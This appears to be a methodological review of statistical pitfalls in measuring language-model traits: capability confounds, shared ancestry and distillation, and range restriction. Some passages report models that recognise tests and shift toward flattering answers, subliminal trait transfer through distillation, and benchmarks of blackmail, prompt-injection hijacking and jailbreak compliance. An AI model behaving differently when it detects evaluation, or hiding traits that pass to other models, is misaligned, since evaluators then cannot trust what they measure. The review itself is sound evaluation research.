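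Capable models may also recognize a test and adjust their answers. Tosato and colleagues mention this as a limitation, but there is little direct evidence on how much it affects trait scores. Their prompt told every model that it was taking part in a psychological evaluation, so larger models had no advantage in detecting the test. They may still have known more about the questionnaire and about which answers psychologists consider healthy. If scores rise with model size on famous items but not on newly written ones, recognition is a likely cause. Tosato and colleagues wrote items suitable for this comparison, for example replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", and found that answers to them varied about as much as answers to the originals.

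### The confound in numbers

If a questionnaire and a behavior test each correlate .70 with capability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate .49 (.70 × .70) with each other. In a study of 25 models, a correlation of that size would pass the usual significance test and look like good evidence of a shared trait.

The standard remedy is a partial correlation. The researcher uses capability to predict each score, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what is left. For scores x and y and capability c, the result is

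$$r_{xy\cdot c}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

In the example, the numerator is .49 − .49, so the partial correlation is zero and the false agreement disappears.

Controlling for capability fully removes the false correlation between two tests only if the researcher measures capability perfectly. If each test correlates .70 with true capability, that alone produces a correlation of .49 between them. A proxy with a reliability of .60, meaning that 60 percent of its variance reflects true capability, correlates with each test at only .70 × √.60, or .54. The product of these two correlations is .294, so the partial correlation is (.49 − .294)/(1 − .294), or about .28, which is more than half of the original .49.

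| Reliability of the capability measure | False correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| .90 | .09 |
| .80 | .16 |
| .60 | .28 |
| .40 | .37 |
| No adjustment | .49 |

A larger sample makes this problem worse. With more than about 50 independent models, the remaining .28 would be statistically significant more often than not, and with 244 it almost always would be. The researcher would then confidently report a relation that remains after adjusting for capability, even though no such relation exists.

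Capability can also hide a real relation between two trait scores. If capability raises one score (r = .70) and lowers the other (r = −.70), a true partial correlation of .50 between them appears as a raw correlation of −.24. Capability did correlate in opposite directions with two measures in the original panel that Wang and colleagues tested, at .60 with success on customer-service tasks and −.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

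### Choosing a measure of capability

Parameter count is the easiest control for open models, but it is a poor one for current systems. Developers of proprietary models usually don't publish it, so Tosato and colleagues had to list the sizes of the two Claude models they tested as unknown. Many recent open models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so a researcher has to decide which number to control for. A reasoning mode can also improve a model's results without adding parameters.

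Better training has further weakened the link between size and capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) computed capability scores of 1.10 for Llama 3 8B, 0.54 for Falcon 40B and −1.86 for Llama 2 7B. The newer Llama 3 8B outscored a model five times its size and scored far higher than its predecessor, which was almost as large.

Training compute also accounts for the amount of training data. Ren and colleagues estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²² operations. They got estimates for 21 of their 26 chat models, and in that sample compute correlated with some benchmarks about as strongly as the capability score did. But compute doesn't reflect improvements in data quality or training methods, and outsiders often have to guess it for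 proprietary models.

Release dates are available for almost every model. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), capability correlated .88 with release date across 757 models. Release date is therefore a good proxy for capability in a panel that spans several years, but it is nearly useless for models released within a few months of each other, and it can't distinguish the small and large versions of one release. The date also reflects everything else that developers changed over time, including how they train assistants to behave, so adjusting for it removes the effects of those changes too.

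A score based on several benchmarks is the most direct measure of capability. Ren and colleagues standardized results on 12 benchmarks and used the first principal component, which captured 70.8 percent of the variance among the chat models. But even good benchmark scores are imperfect. The capability estimate in *The Price of Intelligence* correlated .93 with an index from the research group Epoch AI, but typically only .73 with estimates from individual questions within a benchmark.

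The next table shows how much of the false .49 would remain with each proxy, assuming the proxy's published correlation equals its correlation with true capability. The comparison is rough because the samples differ.

| Proxy | Correlation with capability | False correlation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | .54 to .62 | .37 to .40 |
| Release date | .88 | .18 |
| Benchmark index, judged by another index | .93 | .11 |
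| Benchmark index, judged by individual questions | .73 | .31 |

A benchmark component also reflects the format of the benchmarks it is built from. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models similarly, and that a shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. A component built from multiple-choice tests therefore includes skill at choosing among labeled options. That may be useful when adjusting questionnaire scores, but the component may not adjust scores enough on a behavior test in which another model grades free text. The component should not include the trait tests, because adjusting for it would then remove some of the trait.

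Matching, which means comparing only models with similar capability scores, avoids the assumption that capability has a straight-line effect. For example, GPT-4.1 nano, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B all scored between 49 and 51 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Yet Wang and colleagues found that they resisted 94, 31 and 92 percent, respectively, of attacks that tried to hijack them with instructions hidden in data. A difference in scientific knowledge can't explain such gaps. The drawback of matching is that it leaves fewer subjects. If it reduces 25 models to eight, the 95% interval around a correlation of .40 runs from −.42 to .86.

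The last option is a size ladder, a set of models from one family that differ mainly in size, such as the 1-, 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Because the developer and most of the training recipe stay the same, a ladder shows fairly directly how a trait score changes with size. One ladder is weak evidence, since the scores of four models would rise in perfect order by chance one time in 24. PERSIST's size comparison includes five ladders of three to seven models each, so a good follow-up to its pooled result would be to check whether the trends hold within every family.

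A researcher can also use ladders as a control by subtracting each family's average and comparing only the deviations. But this discards the differences between developers, which may be the largest differences in the traits. In Wang and colleagues' expanded panel of about 40 models, the correlations between capability and two measures of safety averaged only −.14 and .26 within developers, while developers differed considerably at similar levels of capability.

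### A precedent from safety benchmarks

Researchers faced the same problem earlier with tests of AI safety. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They correlated safety benchmarks with their capability score and found that many were closely related to it. Researchers often treat MT-Bench, which uses a language model to rate conversations, as a test of alignment with human preferences. It correlated .79 with capability, which is higher than the average correlation of .68 among capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that such tests largely measure capability, and recommended reporting this correlation for every new safety benchmark.

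The 2026 replies support the warning but complicate the method. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behavior, though, the relation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, was much more closely related to other tests of excessive refusal than to any kind of capability benchmark. Researchers therefore can't assume that capability inflates every trait score.

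Wang and colleagues found that the measured relation also depends on which models are in the panel. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks was −.44 across 21 models, but −.16 when they extended the panel to 40. These estimates are uncertain enough that the true relation may not have changed. Still, researchers shouldn't use an adjustment estimated from someone else's sample.

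They compared AgentHarm with a test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. After adjustment for capability, the two safety scores correlated .72 across 19 models, with an interval of .17 to .97 based on resampling developers. This suggests that willingness to help with harmful requests differs between models and shows up on more than one test, as a trait should. However, the two tests are fairly similar, and both used OpenAI language models as graders. The capability measure also covered only knowledge and reasoning on exam questions, so a model's skill at using tools to carry out tasks might still have affected its AgentHarm score.

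### When adjustment is a mistake

Adjusting for capability isn't always right, because capability can be part of the trait. The Big Five inventory in PERSIST includes "Is ingenious, a deep thinker" as an item for openness and "Does things efficiently" for conscientiousness. In a language model, both items largely describe ability. If a researcher removes everything that capability predicts, the remaining score may no longer measure conscientiousness in the usual sense. Caution also involves some skill, since a model has to recognize danger. Whether that skill is part of the trait is a matter of definition, which the researcher should settle before looking at the data.

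The same training can also affect both capability and a trait. For example, a developer that invests heavily in post-training may produce models that are both more capable and more cautious. Suppose two good tests each correlate .80 with actual caution, and correlate .64 with each other only because both measure caution. If caution correlates .60 with capability, adjusting perfectly for capability lowers the correlation between the tests to .53. If caution correlates .90 with capability, it falls to .25. The tests measure caution equally well in both cases, but the adjustment makes them look poor in the second.

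In other cases, capability is part of how one variable affects another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* cites a large human study in which the persuasive advantage of larger models mostly disappeared once researchers accounted for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. Staying on topic was probably one of the ways larger models persuaded people, so this result doesn't mean they were no more persuasive than smaller ones. Similarly, a thorough model may check its work, which may improve both its benchmark scores and its behavior. Adjusting for the benchmark scores would then remove part of the effect of thoroughness.

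Adjusting for a benchmark score can create a correlation that is absent from the raw data. On a multiple-choice benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers, both knowledge and a willingness to guess raise the score. Suppose the two are unrelated and each correlates .50 with the score. Among models with the same score, those that know more tend to guess less, and the partial correlation between knowledge and guessing is −.33. If cautious models are less willing to guess, they would appear more knowledgeable after the adjustment, though the raw data show no such relation.

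The right analysis depends on what causes what, which correlations alone can't establish. A buyer who wants to predict behavior from a questionnaire can use the raw correlation, whether or not the prediction works through capability. A researcher who wants to know whether the questionnaire measures caution rather than capability needs a correlation adjusted for capability, preferably using several proxies for it. If the correlation is .45 without adjustment, .40 after adjusting for parameter count and .10 after adjusting for a good benchmark index, capability probably explains most of the overlap between the tests. Whether that overlap counts as caution depends on how the study defines the trait.

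## Model families, shared training data and distillation

Models can score alike because they have similar capabilities or because they share an origin. If a developer makes six cautious assistants from the same starting point, a study that includes all six has observed one developer's choices six times. Researchers usually group models by developer to account for this, but models from different developers can also be closely related.

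### Four ways models become related

Models are most closely related when they are fine-tuned from the same base model. They start with the same parameters, and light fine-tuning changes those parameters very little. If the base model's weights are open, different organizations can fine-tune it. For example, OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha come from different groups, but both are fine-tuned from Mistral 7B.

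Shared training data can make models similar even if their developers trained them from scratch. Many developers use versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so their models learn from the same novels, forum arguments and discussions of personality tests.

A shared post-training recipe may matter more for traits. Developers tend to reuse their guidelines, example conversations and human ratings for all the models in a release. A small and a large model can therefore learn the same rules about when to refuse, even though they share no weights.

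Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can link models from otherwise unrelated developers. Stanford's Alpaca (2023), an early example, was fine-tuned from Meta's Llama on examples generated by an OpenAI model. A study that grouped models by developer would miss both links, and one that grouped them by base weights would miss the link to OpenAI.

Distillation is also easy to hide, since it requires only access to the other model's answers. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Contreras tested 25 models, including four from these three companies, and treated each company as unrelated to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the family analysis.

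### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can transfer traits that appear nowhere in the training examples. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers give a teacher model a prompt such as "You are obsessed with cats", ask it to continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tune a student model on those numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes answers enthusiastically that it's cats.

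Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. They think the numbers, though meaningless to a reader, reflect the teacher's particular parameters. If a student starts with nearly the same parameters, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also makes it more like the teacher in other ways.

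The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, the effect may not occur when developers train all of a model's weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results from its models are hard to interpret.

For trait measurement, this hidden transfer matters mainly within model families, where one model might pass a trait to another even if the developer removes every mention of it from the training data. It probably doesn't happen between models from different developers, because they usually start from different base models. But ordinary distillation is enough to make two assistants similar, since a student trained on another assistant's answers to real requests sees many direct examples of its refusals, warnings and tone.

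### Reconstructing a family tree from outputs

Since developers disclose so little, researchers have tried to infer relatedness from what models write. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows a method from population genetics that compares how often populations carry the same variants, or alleles, of the same genes. It treats a language model as a population, the beginning of a text (a context) as a gene, and the tokens that may come next as that gene's alleles. The rate at which a model continues a context with a given token corresponds to the frequency of an allele in a population.

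Yax and colleagues made contexts by taking lines from collections of mathematical text and computer code and cutting each one off at a random point between the 20th and the 100th character. A useful context can be continued in more than one way. Every model continues "May the force be with" in the same way, so that context can't distinguish between them. The researchers chose 128 contexts with 32 continuations each, or 4,096 short queries per model. Models with different tokenizers divide words into tokens differently, so for those models the researchers compared the first four characters of each continuation.

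The similarity of two models is

$$S(P_1,P_2)=\frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_2(a\mid g)^2}}$$

where P(a|g) is the proportion of a model's continuations of context g that begin with a. Suppose there is just one context, "The soup was", which one model continues with "cold" 80 percent of the time and "warm" 20 percent, and another with "cold" 60 percent and "warm" 40 percent. The numerator is .8 × .6 + .2 × .4, or .56. The denominator is √(.68 × .52), or .595, so the similarity is .94. It would be 1 if the two models had the same proportions, and 0 if they never gave the same continuation.

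The repeated continuations are necessary because, with only one per context, even two identical models would often differ by chance, and all the models would look unrelated.

The distance between two models is the negative logarithm of their similarity, which is about .06 in the soup example. An algorithm called neighbor joining then builds the tree. It joins two models that are close to each other relative to their distances from the rest, treats the branching point as a single new member, and repeats until everything is connected.

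Yax and colleagues first tested the method on models descended from Mistral 7B. The developers of these models had disclosed how they made them, so the true family tree was known. With the mathematical contexts, the method reconstructed the tree exactly, including its root, from the five models at its tips. Five models can form 105 different rooted trees, so this was probably not luck. With the code contexts, the method also recovered the branching but put the root in the wrong place.

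They then applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters, and the Llama cluster was divided by version and size. OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model come from different developers but were mixed together in the tree. Yax and colleagues point out that all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, so shared data may explain the resemblance.

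The evidence for closed models is weaker. Chat interfaces add hidden text to the prompt, so two models may not be continuing the same context. Only 14 of the 45 closed models were free of this problem. The rest appear in a separate tree, where Google's PaLM and Gemini models share a branch and Claude models have their own.

A tree also assumes that each model has one parent, but merged models have at least two, and Alpaca effectively does too. The similarity scores don't need this assumption, so they are more useful than the tree for correcting a correlation.

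However, relatedness and capability overlap. Yax and colleagues used the similarity scores to predict benchmark results for model families they had left out of the fitting. The predictions correlated with the true scores at .68 on average, and at .64 on average within families. Adjusting for relatedness may therefore also remove some of the effect of capability.

### Shared mistakes

Another way to measure relatedness is to check whether models make the same mistakes. Agreement on correct answers reveals little, because any two good models will agree on most of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The last three rows of the table come from a regression across all pairs of models and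 show how many percentage points each feature adds to agreement.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation above average in accuracy | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Sharing a company or an architecture makes models' errors more similar, but it explains only a small part of the agreement between models. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures would still agree about 40 percent of the time, three times the chance level. On HELM, high accuracy is associated with a much larger increase in agreement than a shared company is.

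Kim and colleagues also found two models on HELM, one from Google and one from Writer, that made nearly identical errors. Both were wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they picked different wrong options on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Even so, a study that counted them as separate families would almost certainly be counting one model twice.

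More capable models also made more similar mistakes in Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, based on the probability each model gives to each option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions would agree on about 81.3 percent of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90 percent, κ is (.90 − .813)/(1 − .813), or about .46.

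Neither result proves that capable models are related, because unrelated models can also give the same wrong answer when one wrong option is especially tempting or the answer key is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

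Flawed questions like these would make good models look especially similar. Suppose two unrelated models know every answer on a test, but the answer key is wrong on 5 percent of the questions. Their only "errors" are on those questions, where they agree completely, so their κ is 1. Weaker models would also make many real errors, and they could differ on those. Flawed questions probably don't explain the whole trend, but it's unclear how much of it they do explain.

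Bradley also grouped the models by their shared errors. Anthropic's models formed one cluster, and most of Meta's Llama models fell into two neighboring ones. But Llama 3 70B Instruct differed sharply from every other model, including its successor, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The groups depended on the clustering method, and Bradley recommends reading them only as a rough guide.

### Do similar errors imply similar traits?

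Models that make the same factual mistakes don't necessarily have the same traits. Factual errors probably depend mostly on pre-training data and capability, whereas a trait such as caution depends heavily on post-training. A developer could make a model much more cautious by fine-tuning it on thousands of refusals, without changing many of its answers to chemistry questions. Distillation from another company's assistant could also change a model's tone.

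There is little direct evidence on traits. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) grouped six models by their questionnaire profiles and attributed the groups to architecture as well as training data, with particular emphasis on attention, the mechanism by which a network relates different parts of a text to each other. But the models also differ in developer, vocabulary and post-training, and six profiles aren't enough to tell which difference matters. The attention explanation also fits the results poorly, because Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B fell into different groups even though the paper describes them as using the same type of attention.

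The scores Contreras published for each model are more informative, because four of the developers contributed more than one model. The table shows the lowest and highest scores for each of these developers, in standard deviations from the average of all 25 models.

| | Self-reported deference | Self-reported verbosity | Boldness rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (3 models) | 1.42 to 1.61 | −0.43 to 0.59 | −2.07 to 1.39 |
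| OpenAI (4) | −1.00 to 0.17 | −3.72 to 0.36 | −1.15 to −0.02 |
| Google (3) | −1.32 to −0.72 | −0.06 to 1.53 | 0.78 to 2.34 |
| DeepSeek (2) | −0.49 to 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.29 | −0.86 to 0.11 |

Anthropic's three models have nearly equal scores for self-reported deference, but human ratings of the boldness of their writing differ widely between the models. OpenAI's models have similar scores for self-reported verbosity, except GPT-5.4 Nano, which scores about four standard deviations below the other three. Some of the spread in the last column is noise, since each model's rating is based on a few dozen judgments.

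Plisiecki and colleagues also found large gaps between sibling models, so a model's scores are not largely determined by its developer. Developers do seem to matter for some scores, though, and researchers have to estimate how closely sibling models resemble each other separately for each measure.

### How relatedness shrinks a sample

The design effect that *GYROval* applies to repeated observations of one model also works for families. With families of m models each, the design effects for an average score and for a correlation are

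$$\text{DEFF}_{\text{mean}}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad \text{DEFF}_{r}\approx 1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y$$

where ρ is the correlation between the scores of two models from the same family. The subscripts x and y stand for the two tests, such as a questionnaire and a behavior test. Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

The formula for a correlation contains a product because related models distort a correlation only if they resemble each other on both tests. Suppose five models from the same family have the same questionnaire score, but their behavior scores are unrelated. Each model still adds separate evidence about whether the two scores go together. If the five models are identical on both tests, they provide one pair of scores repeated five times. The formula is an approximation and works best when the true correlation is near zero.

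Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models from 49 families, an average of 4.98 per family. If the families were equal in size and both ρ values were .5, the design effects would be 2.99 and 1.995.

| ρ on both tests | Effective sample for a mean | Effective sample for a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 244 | 244 |
| .2 | 136 | 210 |
| .5 | 82 | 122 |
| .8 | 58 | 69 |
| 1 | 49 | 49 |

With 244 independent models, the 95% interval around a correlation of .20 runs from .08 to .32. With an effective sample of 122, it runs from .02 to .36, and with 69 it includes zero.

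Unequal family sizes reduce the effective sample further, because large families contain many more pairs of related models. A good approximation is to replace m with the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the number of models. For Contreras's 25 models this gives 2.04, compared with an average of 1.47 models per developer across the 17 developers. With both ρ values at .5, the effective sample would be about 16 models for a mean and 20 for a correlation.

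The published scores give rough estimates of the real ρ values if each developer counts as a family. An analysis of variance gives about .8 for self-reported deference and .55 for self-reported guardedness, but negative values for boldness and verbosity. For the human ratings, none of the five values is above .1. If these estimates are right, relatedness makes the average self-reported deference much less certain but hardly affects the correlations between self-reports and human ratings. However, the estimates are very imprecise because only four developers have more than one model.

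These calculations also assume that separate families are independent. Suppose most of the 49 families had learned from one of four widely used assistants, forming four groups of 61 models. Even if ρ within these groups were only .1, the effective sample size would be about 35 for a mean and about 152 for a correlation. Weak dependence within large groups can therefore reduce the effective sample size more than strong dependence within small families, and it is much harder to detect.

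### Opposite correlations between and within families

Relatedness between models can also change what a correlation means. The table below gives invented scores for three developers with three models each, and every cell lists the models in the same order.

| Developer | Questionnaire scores for caution | Risky requests declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 30, 25, 20 |
| Y | 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 50, 45, 40 |
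| Z | 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 70, 65, 60 |

The correlation across all nine models is .76. But among models from the same developer, those that describe themselves as more cautious decline fewer risky requests, and the correlation within families is −1. If the percentages of risky requests declined were instead 20, 30 and 20 for X, 40, 50 and 40 for Y, and 60, 70 and 60 for Z, the correlation within families would be zero and the overall correlation would be .86.

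The positive correlation is real, but it comes from differences between developers. Perhaps Z trains its models both to talk about safety and to refuse more often. The questionnaire would then help a buyer choosing between Z and X, but mislead one choosing between two of Z's models. The correlation is also weak evidence that the questionnaire measures caution, because it rests on three developers, which could differ in many other ways. A study with enough models should report the correlations between and within families separately.

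### Five ways to correct for relatedness

The simplest remedy is to keep one model per family. This works reasonably well with 49 families, since a study of 49 independent models has about an 82 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .40. With Contreras's 17 developers, the chance is only about 35 percent. The result can also depend on which model is kept from each family, especially when a family includes one as unusual as GPT-5.4 Nano. Contreras's sample allows 72 different selections, so a researcher could analyze them all and report the range of results, but this would not add information about new families.

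Family intercepts give each family its own baseline, which is equivalent to subtracting family averages. This removes everything that models in a family share, including a common training recipe, but it estimates only correlations within families. Developers with a single model therefore contribute nothing, which excludes 13 of the 17 developers in the 25-model sample. A within-family correlation of .40 in that sample would have the same confidence interval as one from nine independent models, −.36 to .84.

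Multilevel models are a compromise that treats each family's baseline as a draw from a population of families. They still require an estimate of how much families vary, which is difficult to get from only a few families. Unless the researcher enters family averages as a separate predictor, they also blend the between-family and within-family correlations into one number.

A clustered bootstrap keeps every model but resamples whole families, with replacement, instead of single models. With 17 families, each family is missing from about 36 percent of the draws, so one influential developer can make the results vary widely between draws. With four families there are only 35 distinct draws, far too few for a trustworthy interval. Lin recommends this kind of bootstrap as a check on other analyses, not as the main remedy when clusters are few. Contreras's cluster bootstrap resampled models rather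 than families, so it accounted for repeated ratings of one model but not for relatedness between models.

Leaving out one model family at a time shows whether a result depends on a single developer. When Contreras did this, the correlation between self-reported verbosity and human ratings, which was .40 in the full sample, ranged from .20 to .47. No correlation of at least .20 changed sign.

Contreras's factor analysis was repeated 17 times, each time without one developer's models. In 13 of these repetitions, every factor matched its original at .90 or better, where 1 is a perfect match. The largest drop was to .611, for verbosity without OpenAI's four models. The verbosity factor may depend more on one unusual model than on anything OpenAI's models share, because GPT-5.4 Nano alone accounts for more than half of the variance in self-reported verbosity across the 25 models. Repeating the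 analysis with only Nano removed would test this.

Removing Moonshot's only model lowered the match for boldness to .867, close to the .839 from removing Google's three. With so few models, some of these changes reflect the analysis's sensitivity to losing any model, rather than similarity within families. Leaving out families can't reveal dependence between models from different developers, because models related to the missing ones by distillation stay in the sample.

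The last remedy comes from evolutionary biology, where species pose the same problem. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), Joseph Felsenstein described a worst case of 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. Two characteristics can seem strongly correlated across all 40 when the only real evidence is a single difference between the groups. He proposed comparing neighboring branches of the family tree, since differences between two sister species must have arisen after they separated.

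Biologists later generalized this into a regression that uses a matrix of expected similarities between every pair of species. Applied to language models, the regression gives less weight to models with close relatives in the sample. Suppose two of three models have an expected correlation of .9 and the third is unrelated to both. In an average score, the two related models each get a weight of about 26 percent and the third gets 49 percent. The effective sample size is 2.05, so including the second related model adds only about 0.05.

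PhyloLM's similarity scores could supply such a matrix. Unlike the other four remedies, this one doesn't need family labels, so it could account for partial relatedness, merges and undisclosed distillation. But it works only if the matrix reflects how similar the models' traits should be. Similarity in continuing mathematical text may be a poor guide to similarity in caution, and closed chat models are hard to compare this way. A matrix based on the trait tests themselves would be worse, because the adjustment would remove real agreement in caution as if it came from shared ancestry.

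A researcher can estimate from the data how strongly to apply the matrix, from not at all to fully. This requires many families with different degrees of relatedness. With two or three groups of close relatives, the researcher can't distinguish a real relation between two traits from a few accidental differences between the groups, so the result depends largely on the chosen matrix.

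## Post-training that makes assistants score alike

Even models with no shared ancestry may score alike, because most developers train their assistants for similar work and want them to be helpful, polite and calm, and to avoid causing harm. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) says post-training aims for a much narrower range of text than pre-training, because developers select examples that are helpful, polished and popular with raters. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) adds that companies use similar pre-training text, recruit raters from overlapping groups and work under similar safety constraints.

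Relatedness between models reduces the number of independent subjects, whereas similar training may shrink the differences between subjects without changing their number. If fifty independent assistants all score about 4.5 for agreeableness, there is hardly any variance for a second test to correlate with.

### Three reasons for similar scores

Suppose ten assistants all score between 4.6 and 4.8 on a five-point caution questionnaire. They may be about equally cautious. Or the questionnaire may have a ceiling, meaning that its items are so easy to agree with that a fairly cautious model and an extremely cautious one would both choose 5 for "I avoid unnecessary risks". Or the models may all give socially desirable answers, the ones people approve of, but differ in how cautiously they act.

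A researcher can distinguish these explanations by giving the same models other tests.

| Explanation | Harder items | Choices between equally flattering statements | Test of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models are equally cautious | Scores stay alike | Scores stay alike | Models act alike |
| The questionnaire has a ceiling | Differences appear | Differences may appear | Models differ |
| Self-descriptions are socially desirable | Scores may stay alike | Differences may appear | Models differ |

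The behavior test also needs to be able to detect differences between models. If every model declines every request for help with a bomb, the test has a ceiling effect, and their identical scores don't show that the models are equally cautious. Balanced keying can't reveal socially desirable answers, because such answers affect the trait estimate itself.

### How a narrower spread weakens a correlation

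Range restriction is a narrowing of the spread of scores, which weakens correlations even when the underlying relation is unchanged. In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike published correction formulas for it, and the most widely used one is known as Case 2. Rearranged to predict what a study will observe, it is

$$r=\frac{uR}{\sqrt{1-R^2+u^2R^2}}$$

where R is the correlation at full spread, r is the correlation at the narrower spread, and u is the narrower standard deviation divided by the full one. If R is .60 and the spread of questionnaire scores halves, r is .30/√(.64 + .09), or about .35. The table also shows how many independent models a study would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting each correlation.

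| Remaining spread | Observed correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | .60 | 19 |
| Three quarters | .49 | 30 |
| Half | .35 | 61 |
| One quarter | .18 | 229 |

A narrower spread also makes scores less reliable, because the measurement error stays the same while the differences between models shrink. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* gives the standard formula for correcting this, which can be rearranged in the same way:

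$$\text{reliability}_{\text{narrow}}=1-\frac{1-\text{reliability}_{\text{full}}}{u^2}$$

Suppose the full reliability is .80, so that a total variance of 1 consists of 0.80 from real differences and 0.20 from error. Halving the standard deviation of the scores reduces the total variance to 0.25. Error still contributes 0.20, which leaves 0.05 for real differences, so the reliability falls to .20. The standard deviation of the real differences has then shrunk to a quarter of its original value. If it had only halved, their variance would be 0.20 and the reliability would be .50.

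### Did the average move, or did the spread shrink?

If post-training raises every model's agreeableness by half a point, no correlation changes, because each model stays the same distance from the average. Range restriction requires a smaller spread, which a uniform shift can cause if it pushes scores into the top of the scale. Suppose scores average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.50, and post-training would raise them all by 1.2 points. If the scale records everything above 5 as 5, the standard deviation falls to about 0.39.

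Most of the evidence on post-training concerns average scores. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, had more socially desirable Big Five scores on average than their base versions. Only 3 percent of the variance lies between their 244 models, so the spread is small, but this doesn't show that post-training caused it, because base models could be just as close together. If the 244 include both members of each pair, the difference between base and tuned versions adds to the variance between models, and the assistants alone may differ even less.

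Earlier work found a similar shift without any change in training. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied the number of items per prompt. As the number rose from one to 20, GPT-4's average openness score rose from 3.31 to 4.09 and its average neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the change averaged 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

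Models' scores probably shift when they see several items at once because the items together reveal the purpose of the test. With five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five items at once. Rewriting every item in reverse-keyed form cut the shift roughly in half, so a tendency to agree can't explain the whole shift.

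The mean shifted here too, but by different amounts in different models. Going from one item per prompt to ten, the shift ranged from 0.12 points for Llama 2 to 0.71 for GPT-4, with a standard deviation of 0.21 across the eight models. In the earlier illustration of the 3 percent figure, the whole spread between models was about 0.2 points. If the shifts are unrelated to the models' starting scores, socially desirable answering could widen the spread instead of narrowing it.

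Plisiecki and colleagues also found signs that models differ in how strongly they favor socially desirable answers. Their main component correlated strongly (|r| = .91) with scores from a questionnaire designed to detect such answers, although they scored that questionnaire by its first factor instead of its key. They suspect that the component comes from post-training that encourages assistants to be agreeable and discourages them from presenting themselves as human. They doubt that providers aim for a particular position on the component, because models from the same provider can differ widely on it.

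Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. This measures how well a model predicts people, so it isn't direct evidence that post-training makes models score alike. Post-trained models generally predicted people less well than their base models did, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

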